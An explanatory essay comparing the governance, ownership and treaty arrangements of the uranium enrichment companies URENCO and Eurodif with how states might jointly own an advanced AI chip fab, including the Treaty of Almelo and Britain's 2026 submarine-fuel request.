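# URENCO and Eurodif as models for a jointly owned chip fab

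## What enrichment plants and chip fabs make, and why they are compared

URENCO and Eurodif are uranium enrichment companies that groups of governments set up in the early 1970s and owned together. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded URENCO. France led Eurodif, with Belgium, Italy, Spain and later Iran as partners. Enrichment makes fuel for nuclear power stations, but the same process can make the explosive material for a bomb. Both groups of owners had to agree on how to pay for a plant, divide its output and stop its technology from spreading.

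Governments may one day face similar questions about the factories, or fabs, that make advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Only a few of these fabs exist, and each costs tens of billions of dollars. If several states wanted to own one together, they could draw on the two enrichment companies' half a century of experience with rules for joint ownership.

### Enriching uranium

Natural uranium is mostly a mixture of two isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with slightly different weights. About 0.7% of it is uranium-235, whose atoms split readily in a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to around 3.5% for most power reactors and about 93% for weapons.

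Only two enrichment methods were commercially mature when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published its expert group's report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005). Both start by turning the uranium into a gas. In gaseous diffusion, the older method, pumps force the gas through a porous metal barrier, and the lighter molecules get through slightly faster. Each pass enriches the gas very little, so a plant needs more than a thousand stages in a row, all with pumps running, to reach reactor grade. The second method uses gas centrifuges, which are cylinders that spin very fast. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, and pipes carry the lighter gas from near the centre to the next machine. Centrifuges use far less electricity than diffusion plants.

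A power company usually brings its own natural uranium and pays the plant for the effort of separating it. The industry measures that effort in separative work units (SWU). The amount depends on how much uranium-235 the feed, the product and the leftover material (the "tails") contain:

SWU = P·V(x_p) + W·V(x_w) − F·V(x_f), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln[x/(1 − x)]

P, W and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms, and each x is the share of uranium-235 in that material. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture gets closer to being purely one or the other.

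Making a tonne of fuel enriched to 3%, with 0.3% left in the tails, requires about 6.8 tonnes of natural uranium, according to the French senator Jacques Genton (1980) in *Convention intergouvernementale relative à la société Eurodif*, and roughly 3,500 SWU, according to the formula. Genton expected Eurodif's plant to reach 10.8 million SWU a year, enough for about a hundred reactors of 900 megawatts. The IAEA group estimated that a diffusion plant of nearly that size draws some 3,000 megawatts of electricity, the output of about three large reactors.

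Most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb comes early. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. When uranium is enriched to 3.5% uranium-235, that number falls to about 28, and at 20%, a level that some research reactors use, it falls to four. A plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel has therefore already removed four-fifths of the unwanted atoms. The IAEA group put reactor fuel at six-tenths of the way to weapons grade in terms of separative work, and 20% material at nine-tenths. It also estimated that the centrifuges needed to produce one bomb's worth would fit in a good-sized conference room, and that an established plant could produce that amount in as little as a few months.

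Inspectors care about what an enrichment plant could make as well as what it does make. Commercial enrichment also still has military ties. Britain has asked URENCO, which runs a commercial plant at Capenhurst in north-west England, to support Britain's military enrichment programme, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026).

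### How Europe split into two camps

Eurodif began as a European study group that aimed to supply Europe's power stations without relying solely on American and Soviet enrichment. By Genton's account, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands joined the first discussions. France had mastered diffusion at its Pierrelatte works and wanted to build on that method. The other three preferred the centrifuge, so they left and pursued it through URENCO under the Treaty of Almelo. Sweden dropped out too, and Eurodif became a French company with foreign shareholders rather than the great European undertaking Genton had hoped for. URENCO's three founding states shared centrifuge know-how among themselves, whereas France kept the design of Eurodif's barriers from its partners, who owned part of a "black box". The IAEA group pointed out that neither company was founded mainly to stop the spread of nuclear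 weapons. URENCO's founders wanted secure fuel at a competitive price, which none of them could get by developing the centrifuge for its own power stations alone. They also believed that joint political control would help to contain the technology.

### Making chips

A fab's raw material is the wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. Machines lay a thin film on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive layer, project a pattern onto it and etch away what the pattern leaves unprotected. Other steps implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. The fab repeats these steps until the wafer holds many copies of a circuit, then tests the wafer and cuts it into chips. The process can take more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, use as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental,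 Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

Chipmakers call each generation of this technology a process node and give it a name such as "2-nanometre". The number once described the size of a feature on the chip but is now mostly a label. A newer node generally fits more transistors in the same area and uses less electricity for the same calculation.

A fab buys its machines from toolmakers. ASML of the Netherlands supplies the lithography machines that print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA supply much of the rest. To make chips with these machines, engineers also need a process recipe, which sets the temperatures, pressures, gas flows and timings for every step, and the order of the steps. They keep adjusting the recipe for as long as the line operates.

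Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, shows whether they have got it right. In the simplest model, defects land on the wafer at random, and yield = e^(−A·D), where A is the area of the chip and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. AI chips are very large, which makes them vulnerable. Suppose a chip covers eight square centimetres, so that about 60 fit on a wafer. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre the yield is 45%, or 27 good chips. With 0.2 it drops to 20%, or 12. The wafer costs the same to process in both cases, so the second fab pays more than twice as much for each chip it can sell. (Designers soften the blow by adding spare circuits, but the direction holds.)

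Money alone has not produced many competitors in advanced chipmaking. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) lists two barriers to making the most advanced chips: plants that cost tens of billions of dollars, and the specialised know-how needed to reach a profitable yield.

Designing chips is a separate business from making them. *CST Advice on a Sovereign AI Chip Design Industry*, by the British government's Council for Science and Technology, likens the designer to an architect and the manufacturer to a building firm. It puts the cost of designing a leading-edge chip at $50–100 million and the cost of a fab at about $20 billion. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and its rivals include AMD and Broadcom. TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea dominate the manufacture of advanced chips for other firms, while Intel designs chips and runs its own fabs. China's emerging supply chain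 already produces some notable AI chips.

The stages around the fab are nearly as concentrated. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) counts only a handful of companies or plants worldwide in each of four parts of the supply chain: fabs, packaging plants that assemble finished chips, makers of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and suppliers of extreme ultraviolet machines.

### How far the comparison goes

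Writers on AI governance compare chips to uranium because chips, unlike data or algorithms, are physical objects that are hard to make and can be counted. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, by tracking where they are and keeping them from rogue actors. It also likens chipmaking to enrichment because both require intricate processes and a great deal of money. Chips may even be easier to control in one respect, because parts of their supply chain are more concentrated. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use items on the nuclear suppliers' control list, while some steps in the chip supply chain depend on a single company.

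That second work, however, compares a chip to a centrifuge, and a data centre, where thousands of chips train an AI model, to an enrichment plant. On that comparison, the counterpart of a fab is the factory that builds centrifuges. The difference matters for anyone looking for a precedent, because URENCO and Eurodif sold a service to power companies. A power company that receives enriched uranium learns nothing about how to enrich more, and it has to buy again once it has used the fuel. A chip, by contrast, works for years, and its owner can use it for almost any problem. In that respect a fab has something in common with Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), the centrifuge maker that URENCO and the French company Orano own in equal halves.

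Chips also give off no radiation, so border guards cannot detect them as they can nuclear material. A finished AI model is a file, and once someone has released it, others can run it without the enormous computing power used to train it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes this objection and adds that better algorithms can partly substitute for better chips. These are strong arguments against relying on chips alone to control AI. They are less relevant to whether several states could run a fab together, but they do affect why states would want to, because a share in a fab is worth most while chips remain the scarce input to AI.

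### Who has proposed joint ownership

If advanced chips are the scarce input to powerful AI, states could jointly own the plants that make them, each paying part of the cost and taking part of the output, as they have done with enrichment. Under most of the published plans, states would instead jointly own AI development and buy the chips.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is an early example. It proposes giving one highly secure international laboratory a monopoly on advanced AI and banning such work everywhere else. The laboratory's members would use export controls to restrict who can build chipmaking capacity, but they would not own any.

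Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and leading companies build giant computing clusters together, and lists TSMC, ASML and Nvidia as possible partners. Belfield considers CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that many such plans cite, a poor model because its research has no significant military use. Belfield suggests that the F-35 fighter programme is a closer match. Countries in that programme fall into tiers according to how much they pay, and their tier affects how much technology they receive and how early they get the aircraft.

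In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a plan for countries other than the United States and China. They put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%, and argue that mid-sized economies can keep up only by pooling their computing capacity. They cite CERN and Airbus as precedents. They advise concentrating on AI models rather than trying to end every foreign dependency at once.

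The research organisation Forethought has worked out the ownership terms in the most detail. Its paper *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on Intelsat, the organisation that states created to own a global satellite communications system. A follow-up note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), would give the United States 52% of the equity and split 15% among eight other founders. Countries that agree to stay out of the race to build AGI would receive 10%, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Four of the founders, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are included because the chip supply chain depends on them. Taiwan is not a founder, to make it easier for China to join. Even in this plan, the members would share data centres and AI models, but the fabs would stay with their present owners. The project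 would try to persuade TSMC and ASML to expand, and would secure priority for its orders.

Proposals that deal directly with fabs tend to be about policing them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers inspecting fabs, capping their output and shutting them down. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let production continue under monitoring. None of these measures requires the inspector to own any part of a fab. Guerreschi's *Building a Democratic Global Governance of AI through a Public-Private Consortium*, however, calls for an international consortium covering both AI and AI chips.

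The chip industry is familiar with shared ownership among companies, but not among states. Charlene Chen of DIGITIMES Asia reported in March 2025 that TSMC had proposed a joint venture with Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm to run Intel's fabs, in which TSMC would hold no more than half. Five months later, according to Clifford Chance's *Strategic AI Infrastructure*, the American government agreed to take 10% of Intel, a stake held by one state rather than shared among several.

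Nobody appears to have described in detail a fab modelled on URENCO or Eurodif. This is a little surprising, because people who write about AI often borrow from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that do so. Nuclear specialists took an interest in the two companies much earlier, and the IAEA group called them ready-made precedents for new joint plants. The group thought URENCO's model suited partners that each had their own know-how, and Eurodif's suited groups in which most partners had none. Very few countries are home to a company that can run a leading-edge fab, so most groups of states that might want to own one would be closer to Eurodif's position.

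## How URENCO's owners and governments share control

Two bodies control URENCO. A board runs the company on behalf of its shareholders. The Joint Committee, on which the British, Dutch and German governments each have one representative, supervises what happens to the centrifuge technology and the uranium. Britain and the Netherlands influence both bodies because they own shares and sit on the committee. Germany's government has only its committee seat, although newspapers reported in November 2026 that it planned to buy shares.

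### The company and the committee

The British government holds one third of the shares through Enrichment Investments Limited, and the Dutch government holds another third through Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland. Two German power companies, E.ON and RWE, split the last third equally through a holding company, according to Urenco's *Governance*.

The board decides strategy and leaves daily management to the executives. Because URENCO is an English company, English law requires each director to act in the way he or she believes will most benefit the shareholders as a whole. This limits how far any one shareholder can use the board for its own ends. For example, a director who put the Royal Navy's needs ahead of the company's interests could breach that duty.

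The Joint Committee has no part in daily operations. If a power company outside the three countries wants to buy enrichment from URENCO, the sales staff agree the price, quantity and delivery dates, and the committee decides whether the enriched uranium may leave the three countries. URENCO's executives meet the committee periodically, so they can find out which sales might cause trouble.

This division comes from the Treaty of Almelo, which the three governments signed in that Dutch town on 4 March 1970 and which came into force on 19 July 1971. The official English text is the UK Government's *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971). Together with company law, its seventeen articles distribute the main decisions like this:

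| Decision | Who takes it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy, prices, daily operations | URENCO's board and executives | Company law and shareholder agreements |
| Exports of uranium or equipment, licences, transfers of know-how | Joint Committee | Unanimous vote |
| Changes in ownership, sites for major plants | Joint Committee | Unanimous vote |
| Secrecy rules and safeguards against military misuse | Joint Committee | Unanimous vote |
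| Amendments to the treaty | Joint Committee, then all three governments | Unanimous vote, then acceptance in writing |
| Disputes that the governments cannot settle | Three arbitrators | Majority vote, no appeal |
| Withdrawal from the treaty | Any one government | One year's notice, after the first ten years |

### One country, one vote

Article I entitles each government to an equal share in the joint companies. A government can take up its share itself or nominate a company to do so, which is how E.ON and RWE come to hold the German third. The article also commits the partners to merging their research into a single programme, run by the joint companies, so that the centrifuge can compete with other sources of enriched uranium.

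Under Article II, each government has one vote on the Joint Committee, regardless of how much of the company its nominee owns, and every decision must be unanimous. The chairmanship passes to a different country each year, and the three governments split the committee's expenses equally. Besides the matters in the table, the committee approves any research that the three governments fund jointly. It also settles questions about what the treaty means when the company asks.

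Until the partners had built their first 350 tonnes a year of separative work capacity, the committee also had to approve clauses with major financial consequences in the main contracts between the joint companies. (A tonne of separative work is 1,000 SWU, so this first stage was about 3% of the capacity planned for Eurodif's plant.) The governments evidently wanted close control of the money while the technology was unproven.

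The committee can issue legally binding directives to URENCO, but only on subjects that the treaty assigns to the committee. It therefore could not order the company to cut its prices or replace its chief executive.

The committee's decisions must be unanimous, so any one government can block a new proposal or a change to existing rules. One government can prevent URENCO from licensing its technology to a company in another country. But a government that thinks the common secrecy rules are too lax needs both of the others to agree before the committee can tighten them. A group that cared mainly about secrecy might let any single member impose a stricter rule temporarily, but the Treaty of Almelo has no such provision.

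A proposed sale to Brazil tested the export veto. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil a series of nuclear power stations, and URENCO was to supply enriched uranium for them. Brazil had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many Dutch members of parliament feared that it might one day extract plutonium from the spent fuel for weapons. They pressed their government to insist on stricter controls, while Britain and West Germany wanted to go ahead. The Dutch government withheld its consent until 1978, delaying the sale over a concern that had little to do with protecting the centrifuge.

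The quarrel also gave West Germany another reason to want an enrichment plant on its own soil, and it opened one at Gronau, near the Dutch border, in 1985. The plant could give German customers more confidence in their supply, but the Netherlands could still veto its exports, because exports from Gronau need the same three votes as those from Almelo or Capenhurst.

### What each partner gave up, and what it got

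Article III bars each government from using the gas centrifuge commercially, or helping anyone else to do so, except through the collaboration. Without this rule, a partner could have learned what it needed from the other two and then set up a rival to the joint venture.

The same article covers new ideas. If a Dutch laboratory thinks of a better rotor (the part of the centrifuge that spins) and the Dutch government wants to pay for commercial research on it, the government must first offer the project to the joint company, which has four months to accept. If the company declines, the Dutch may do the research at their own expense. Once they have results, they must offer those to the company too, on fair and reasonable terms, and wait another four months before they may use the invention without their partners.

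This procedure prevents a partner from keeping its best commercial ideas to itself while using everyone else's. It also ensures that the other partners can't block an idea by showing no interest in it, because the inventor is free to continue after a fixed wait of eight months. That wait was probably tolerable in a field where a new machine took years to develop, but it would be a long time in chipmaking, where engineers adjust their process recipes continually.

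In return for these limits, each country gained a claim on the plants. URENCO has to do its best to meet every order from customers in the three countries, even when that means building new capacity. It must fill an order if the customer's country, or companies in it, will provide whatever money is missing. Suppose German power companies place orders that require a €900 million extension, and URENCO and the other two governments will raise €500 million. If Germany provides the remaining €400 million, URENCO must fill the orders.

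The rule helps partners that want different amounts of enrichment avoid disputes, because a country with an ambitious reactor programme can have more capacity without making countries with modest programmes pay for it. States that shared a fab would face a similar problem if their demand for AI chips grew at different speeds. The rule would be harder to apply to a fab, though, because URENCO can expand by adding centrifuges in fairly small steps, while a new fab is a single huge investment.

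Article IV of the treaty limits how the partner governments may use the centrifuge know-how they share. A government may use what it receives only for the collaboration, unless the partners agree otherwise, and may not pass it to anyone else for other purposes.

### Weapons, disputes and leaving

Article VI of the treaty treats Britain differently from West Germany and the Netherlands because only Britain had nuclear weapons when it signed. All three governments promise that nothing from the collaboration will help a "non-nuclear-weapon state" acquire a bomb. The treaty defines this as any state that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The definition excludes Britain, which tested its first bomb in 1952, but includes West Germany and the Netherlands, so those two in effect promised not to use the centrifuge to make their own bombs.

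Under a separate promise, the joint companies may not produce weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons, wherever they operate. Article VII backs both promises with safeguards, meaning inspections and records that account for the uranium. These safeguards relied on Euratom (the European nuclear agency), the IAEA and Britain's own accounting system. The treaty also provides for the partners to exchange visits.

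If the governments disagree about what the treaty means, the Joint Committee tries to settle it first, and then the governments themselves try. After that, any government involved can ask for arbitration. In a dispute between two governments, each appoints an arbitrator, and the two arbitrators choose a chairman. When all three are involved, the two on the same side appoint one arbitrator between them, so that they cannot outnumber the third. If someone fails to make an appointment in time, the president of the European Court of Human Rights can make it.

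Arbitration could resolve some of the deadlocks that unanimity can cause, but any other partner can stop a case from going to arbitration by objecting on security grounds. The partners are most likely to clash over exports, secrecy or military use, and almost any dispute about these could prompt a security objection. Arbitration is therefore dependable only for disputes about money and patents.

Leaving is simpler. From July 1981, ten years after the treaty took effect, any government could withdraw on one year's notice. The partners would then have to negotiate the consequences. Under Article XVII, the rules on secrecy, weapons and safeguards would stay in force until the partners agreed on lasting replacements, so a government that left during a dispute would still have to protect the others' classified information.

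The article does not extend the same protection to Article III. A country that left would apparently be free to compete with its former partners, unless it agreed not to during the exit negotiations. The secrecy rules would still stop it from passing designs to outsiders, but its engineers would keep what they knew. The founders may have accepted this because each had already been developing centrifuges before joining. Partners would find it much harder to accept if a member joined without the technology and left knowing how to use it, so a group building a fab around one member's process recipes would need a stricter exit clause.

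### How the partners rearranged the company

For much of its first two decades, URENCO was nothing like the treaty's description of a tightly knit enterprise with one research programme and three equal owners.

The British, Dutch and German partners first set up two joint companies. URENCO was to sell enrichment and look after the plants, and Centec was to develop and supply the centrifuges. The partners planned to use a common centrifuge, but each had come with its own designs, laboratories and manufacturers, and from 1974 each developed its own machine.

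Ownership of the plants also shifted toward the host countries. The partners first owned each plant in equal thirds. The host country's partner later held two-thirds, and then 90%. By then, the Capenhurst plant was British and the Almelo plant Dutch in most of the ways that matter to an investor. The other two partners held the remaining 10% between them, which kept them linked to the plant but left them carrying little of the cost or risk.

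None of this necessarily broke the treaty. Article I gives each partner a right to an equal share but does not oblige it to take that share. Article II allows the partners to change the ownership of the joint companies if the committee agrees. The financing rule in Article III also encourages national plants. A country that can get extra capacity by paying for it will often want that capacity at home, along with the jobs and the orders for its manufacturers. Its partners have little reason to pay a third of the cost of a plant that mainly serves someone else.

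Separate development let three teams try three designs, so the whole venture would not fail if one team did. But each partner had to support its own engineers and factories, and the plants used different machines. In the early 1990s the partners brought their enrichment business back into a single company, which they owned in equal thirds. URENCO has essentially the same ownership structure now.

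The Treaty of Almelo needed little change as ownership of the plants shifted from joint to national and back again. The three governments kept the Joint Committee, the vetoes and the ban on competing with the venture. This is some of the best evidence that separating government supervision from ownership was useful. If the treaty had fixed the ownership of every plant, the partners would have had to renegotiate their security rules each time they rearranged their investments. The history also shows that the governments could supervise the plants together without owning equal shares of each one.

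This loose arrangement may not suit other ventures. The three countries were close allies with similar economies, and each had its own centrifuge industry. When they could not agree on a common machine, each could pursue its own design without losing access to the technology. The same arrangement would be of little use to a partner without its own process.

### The sale that never happened

The two layers came into conflict when the owners tried to sell. In April 2013 the British government announced plans to sell its third of URENCO to raise money. E.ON and RWE also wanted to leave, because Germany had decided two years earlier to close its nuclear power stations. The Dutch government was more reluctant, but it might have had little influence over the company if it kept its third while private investors held the rest, so it too said it was prepared to sell if the right protections were in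 place.

URENCO had three willing sellers, but a change of owners needed the approval of all three governments, including Germany's, which owned no shares. The governments had to decide which investors would be acceptable, how to keep those investors away from classified technology, and what powers to retain after the sale. They never agreed on conditions, and the plan to sell lapsed.

umweltFAIRaendern's *Militärische Interessen* (2026), an article on an anti-nuclear campaign site, recounts that E.ON and RWE said repeatedly over many years that they wanted to sell their shares in URENCO, but that they could not do so without the consent of all three governments. The site is hostile to URENCO, but its account of the consent rule is consistent with the treaty.

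The vetoes worked as the founders intended, but at the shareholders' expense. An owner that cannot freely sell its stake cannot easily recover its money when its plans change, as E.ON's and RWE's did. Companies asked to invest in a jointly owned fab would probably want either a promise from the governments to buy them out on agreed terms or a higher return to make up for being locked in.

### Britain asks for help with submarine fuel

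The Treaty of Almelo has faced one of its most serious tests in 2026. Britain's submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, which Britain stopped making in 1962 and has since obtained from the United States. The United States stopped making it in 1992 and has been drawing on old stocks. In November 2024 the British government announced that it wanted to be able to make reactor fuel for defence again. On 29 June 2026 URENCO disclosed that Britain had formally asked for its help. The company later confirmed to the German newspaper taz that the request concerned the Capenhurst site (Wyputta, 2026, *Deutscher Urananreicherer*).

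The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts, examined whether the treaty would stop Britain from using URENCO to make fuel for submarine reactors, and concluded that the obstacles are mostly political. Article VI bars URENCO from making weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons. The ban does not cover submarine fuel, even though it is made of the same material, because a submarine reactor is not a weapon. An inspector cannot tell from a sample what the uranium is for, so Britain would need some way to show that none of it was going into warheads.

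Britain could try to make the fuel in URENCO's existing plant at Capenhurst. Article VII would keep the plant under safeguards, but Britain, as a nuclear-weapon state, could legally withdraw the military material from safeguards. The panel considers URENCO's ownership a greater difficulty. The partners created the company to enrich uranium commercially, and the panel thinks they would be unlikely to agree to produce military material in one of its plants.

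A separate plant, which Britain would own and run outside URENCO, looks easier. Article III forbids the partners only from "commercial exploitation" of the centrifuge outside the venture, and a plant that supplies the Royal Navy and sells nothing is not obviously commercial. On the panel's reading, neither the ban on competing nor the safeguards in Article VII would apply to it.

The founders mainly wanted to stop one another from becoming business rivals, and the word "commercial" was enough for that. It also left military uses largely to other rules, which bind Germany and the Netherlands much more tightly than Britain. It is hard to tell from the text alone whether this was an oversight or a concession to Britain.

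Article IV gives an objector more grounds than the panel's analysis suggests. It restricts what a government may do with information it receives under the treaty, with no exception for non-commercial use. A partner could argue that a British naval plant would use Dutch and German know-how for a purpose outside the collaboration. Britain could reply that buying finished centrifuges gives the government no information, or that the partners agreed to such use long ago. If the dispute reached arbitration, Britain could stop the case by objecting on security grounds.

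#### The Dutch reply

The Dutch government responded to URENCO's announcement the same day in a letter from the foreign minister to parliament, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2026). The foreign minister also wrote on behalf of the finance minister, whose ministry manages the state's shareholdings, so the state was responding as both supervisor and owner.

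According to the letter, when the partners founded URENCO, Britain had reserved the right to use the company's technology for national defence, and URENCO was obliged to cooperate. The cabinet added that Britain's plan contributed to the security of the Netherlands and its allies. According to an accompanying memo, the request was compatible with the Treaty of Almelo and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and further details had to remain secret. The government gave no sign that it would ask parliament to approve the request.

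The letter does not make entirely clear where the obligation comes from. The panel could not establish whether anyone had written down Britain's reservation at the time. None of the treaty's seventeen articles expressly requires URENCO to assist a member's armed forces. The closest is the duty in Article III to meet orders from customers in the three countries, which does not distinguish between a power company and a navy. But that duty concerns orders for enrichment, and is hard to read as a duty to help build a separate military plant. If the obligation rests on an unpublished understanding from 1970, then the treaty does not set out everything the partners owe one another.

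#### Where a partner could still say no

The Joint Committee can refuse to let centrifuges go to outsiders, but according to the panel, it has no explicit power to refuse them to one of its own members. Neither does the committee that supervises ETC, the centrifuge maker that URENCO and Orano share. A government that wanted to stop Britain from buying centrifuges would have to get its representatives within ETC itself to vote against the sale. The panel says the Netherlands, Germany and France could do this.

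France has little reason to object, because it uses a plant with ETC centrifuges to make fuel for its own naval reactors, though at lower enrichment. The Netherlands has already given its support. If Germany objected, its government would have to persuade E.ON and RWE, the two private companies that hold the German votes in URENCO, to vote as it wished. Even then, the outcome would depend on whether the shareholder agreements allow a one-third shareholder to block such a decision.

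A decision taken this way would also be less visible. The panel notes that it would technically be an internal company matter, even if governments gave the instructions, and that the public might learn little about it. Parliaments can question a minister about a vote on the Joint Committee, but they may find it harder to get an answer about a boardroom vote, because the minister can plead commercial confidentiality.

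### Germany moves to become an owner

The German government had taken no public position on the British request when the panel published its analysis. In mid-November 2026, the press reported that it wanted to buy the third of URENCO held by E.ON and RWE. Nieuws.nl's *Duitsland wil belang in uraniumverrijker Urenco kopen* (2026), citing the German newspaper Welt, reported that the government was willing to pay €4 billion, which would value the whole company at about €12 billion. The government and both power companies declined to comment, according to taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026), which described the government's motives as geostrategic.

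Government sources told the newspaper Handelsblatt that the aim was to secure European control over an important supplier of nuclear fuel (cited in Stenlund, 2026, *Tysklands energiplan*). The shares have had no strategic value for the sellers, E.ON and RWE, since Germany gave up nuclear power. People familiar with the matter also gave URENCO's growing military role as a reason for selling, according to a local news site quoted by umweltFAIRaendern.

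German politicians disagreed about that military role. Wyputta (2026) reported in *Atomare Rüstung* that Mona Neubaur, the Green economy minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, said she was stunned by the plan and objected to public money supporting a shift from energy to military use. Her ministry is also the nuclear regulator for the state, where the Gronau plant is located. Roderich Kiesewetter, a defence specialist in the governing Christian Democratic party, welcomed the plan, according to *Kiesewetter begrüßt geplanten Urenco-Einstieg des Bundes* (2026).

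If the German government owned the shares, it could vote for or against the British plant without having to go through E.ON and RWE. The purchase alone would therefore not show whether Germany means to support Britain or restrain it. The government would also find it harder to stay silent. The panel suggested that it had been under less pressure to comment because private companies held the German stake.

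Britain and the Netherlands would probably have to approve the change of owner in the Joint Committee. They should find this easier than the sale they discussed in 2013, since the shares would go to a government that already helps to supervise the company, and no outsider would gain access to the technology. The three governments would then own all of URENCO as well as supervise it, with no private shareholder to press for profit when they had other plans for the company.

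## How Eurodif sold shares of its output, and what happened to Iran's

URENCO's founders signed a treaty and then built their companies under it, but Eurodif's partners founded their company first, in November 1973. The French, Belgian and Spanish governments signed an agreement about it only in March 1980, when the plant was already producing. Until then the partners relied on French company law and their contracts.

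Each partner's shareholding fixed its offtake share, the part of the plant's output that it could take and had to pay for. A partner with a tenth of the capital got a tenth of the separative work. This gave countries without enrichment technology a source of fuel, and Eurodif committed customers years before it had anything to sell. The obligation to pay became a problem for partners whose plans changed. Italy had signed up for more than it could use and had to negotiate a smaller share. Iran gave up its nuclear programme, stopped paying, and took twelve years to recover the $1 billion it had lent.

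### A French company on French soil

Eurodif was a *société anonyme*, an ordinary French company with shareholders, formed to build and run a gaseous diffusion plant at Tricastin in the Rhône valley. Only French law governed its operation, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. The French state also backed the project financially. On 23 November 1973, four days before the company was founded, the industry minister, Jean Charbonnel, told the National Assembly that the government guaranteed the works would be completed.

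The plant cost about 15 billion francs, according to Genton's October 1980 report asking the French Senate to approve the agreement signed that March. Construction began at the end of 1974. Eurodif made its first delivery to the French electricity company EDF in April 1979 and expected to reach full capacity in 1982. Genton credited the engineers with keeping to schedule and budget, which is unusual for a nuclear project of this size.

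The partners argued hard over where to build the plant. Belgium and Italy offered sites that were as good as Tricastin or better on economic and technical grounds, and Italy offered more generous tax terms than France. France won because its atomic energy commission, the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), promoted the project, owned the diffusion process, and made full use of the influence this gave it. Genton admitted that the outcome left the Italians somewhat bitter.

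The prize was large. French companies received 75% of the orders for the plant, worth some 11 billion francs, and firms in the two surrounding regions did about 4 billion francs of business. Work on the site came to 26 million hours, enough to employ more than 16,000 people for a year, and manufacturing in France took another 100 million hours. Genton estimated that French firms would have lost more than a third of these orders if the plant had gone to Italy. He also expected it to bring in 70 billion francs of foreign currency, net, over its first fifteen years at full production. (Genton was defending the plant's tax exemptions, so he had reason to stress the benefits.)

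French investors held just over half of the capital in 1980, so France's share of the orders was well above its share of the ownership. A fab's host country could not count on the same advantage, because most of the cost of a fab is machinery, which comes from a few toolmakers in several countries wherever the fab is located.

Genton listed two further benefits of the French site. It made the secret of the diffusion barriers easier to protect, and it spared France the political risk of depending on a foreign plant for a crucial stage of its fuel supply. The other partners could not avoid that risk, because even as shareholders they would be buying their fuel from a plant in another country.

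### Tax terms agreed six years late

If a jointly owned plant pays normal taxes, the host government taxes its partners' profits as well as its own. To avoid this, the agreement of 20 March 1980 exempted Eurodif from French corporation tax in proportion to the shares that foreign public bodies held. France taxed the part of the profit that belonged to its own public owners, but refunded the tax to the company.

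Under other clauses, Eurodif paid no duty on the cash its shareholders invested, and the state refunded its unrecovered value-added tax on construction every month. Foreign public shareholders could also take their dividends home untaxed. In practice, foreign lenders paid no French tax on interest from loans that financed the plant.

Local authorities also gave up revenue. Eurodif paid no local taxes until the end of 1981, and in exchange it gave the surrounding towns and departments 50 million francs in three yearly instalments. For the next ten years it would pay business and property taxes on half the usual base. Genton calculated that the taxes from Eurodif and the neighbouring power station would still come to about five times what the complex cost the local authorities.

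The tax terms applied retroactively from Eurodif's founding. Genton thought this was probably poor financial practice, and complained that the government had left parliament to approve something already done. He still recommended approval because he saw the concessions as necessary to get the plant, for which Italy had offered better ones.

The delay also let the partners bargain. Italy refused to sign in March 1980 because it was still negotiating a smaller share in the company. It apparently also wanted to protest the 50 million francs for local authorities, which France had added after the partners agreed on the site. Italy later decided to join the agreement. If the partners had settled the taxes before construction began, Italy could not have held back its signature over an unrelated dispute.

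The second half of the agreement resembled the weapons clauses of the Treaty of Almelo. The partners promised to keep the enriched uranium from any non-nuclear-weapon state that would not accept the same limits on its use. Euratom and the IAEA would carry out the inspections. The plant could enrich uranium only to low levels and not produce material for military purposes.

### What a share bought

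Working out who owned Eurodif takes a little arithmetic, because one of its shareholders was itself a joint company. In 1980 the largest direct shareholder was Cogema, the CEA's wholly owned nuclear fuel company, with 36.53%. Another 25% belonged to Sofidif, which France and Iran had created together. Cogema owned 60% of Sofidif, and the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran owned the other 40%. The two countries' interests in Eurodif were therefore:

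France: 36.53% + (60% × 25%) = 51.53%

Iran: 40% × 25% = 10%

Eurodif's full capacity was 10.8 million SWU a year, of which France could take about 5.6 million and Iran about 1.1 million. Two Italian state bodies held 8.125% each. A Belgian company and the Spanish company ENUSA each held 11.11%.

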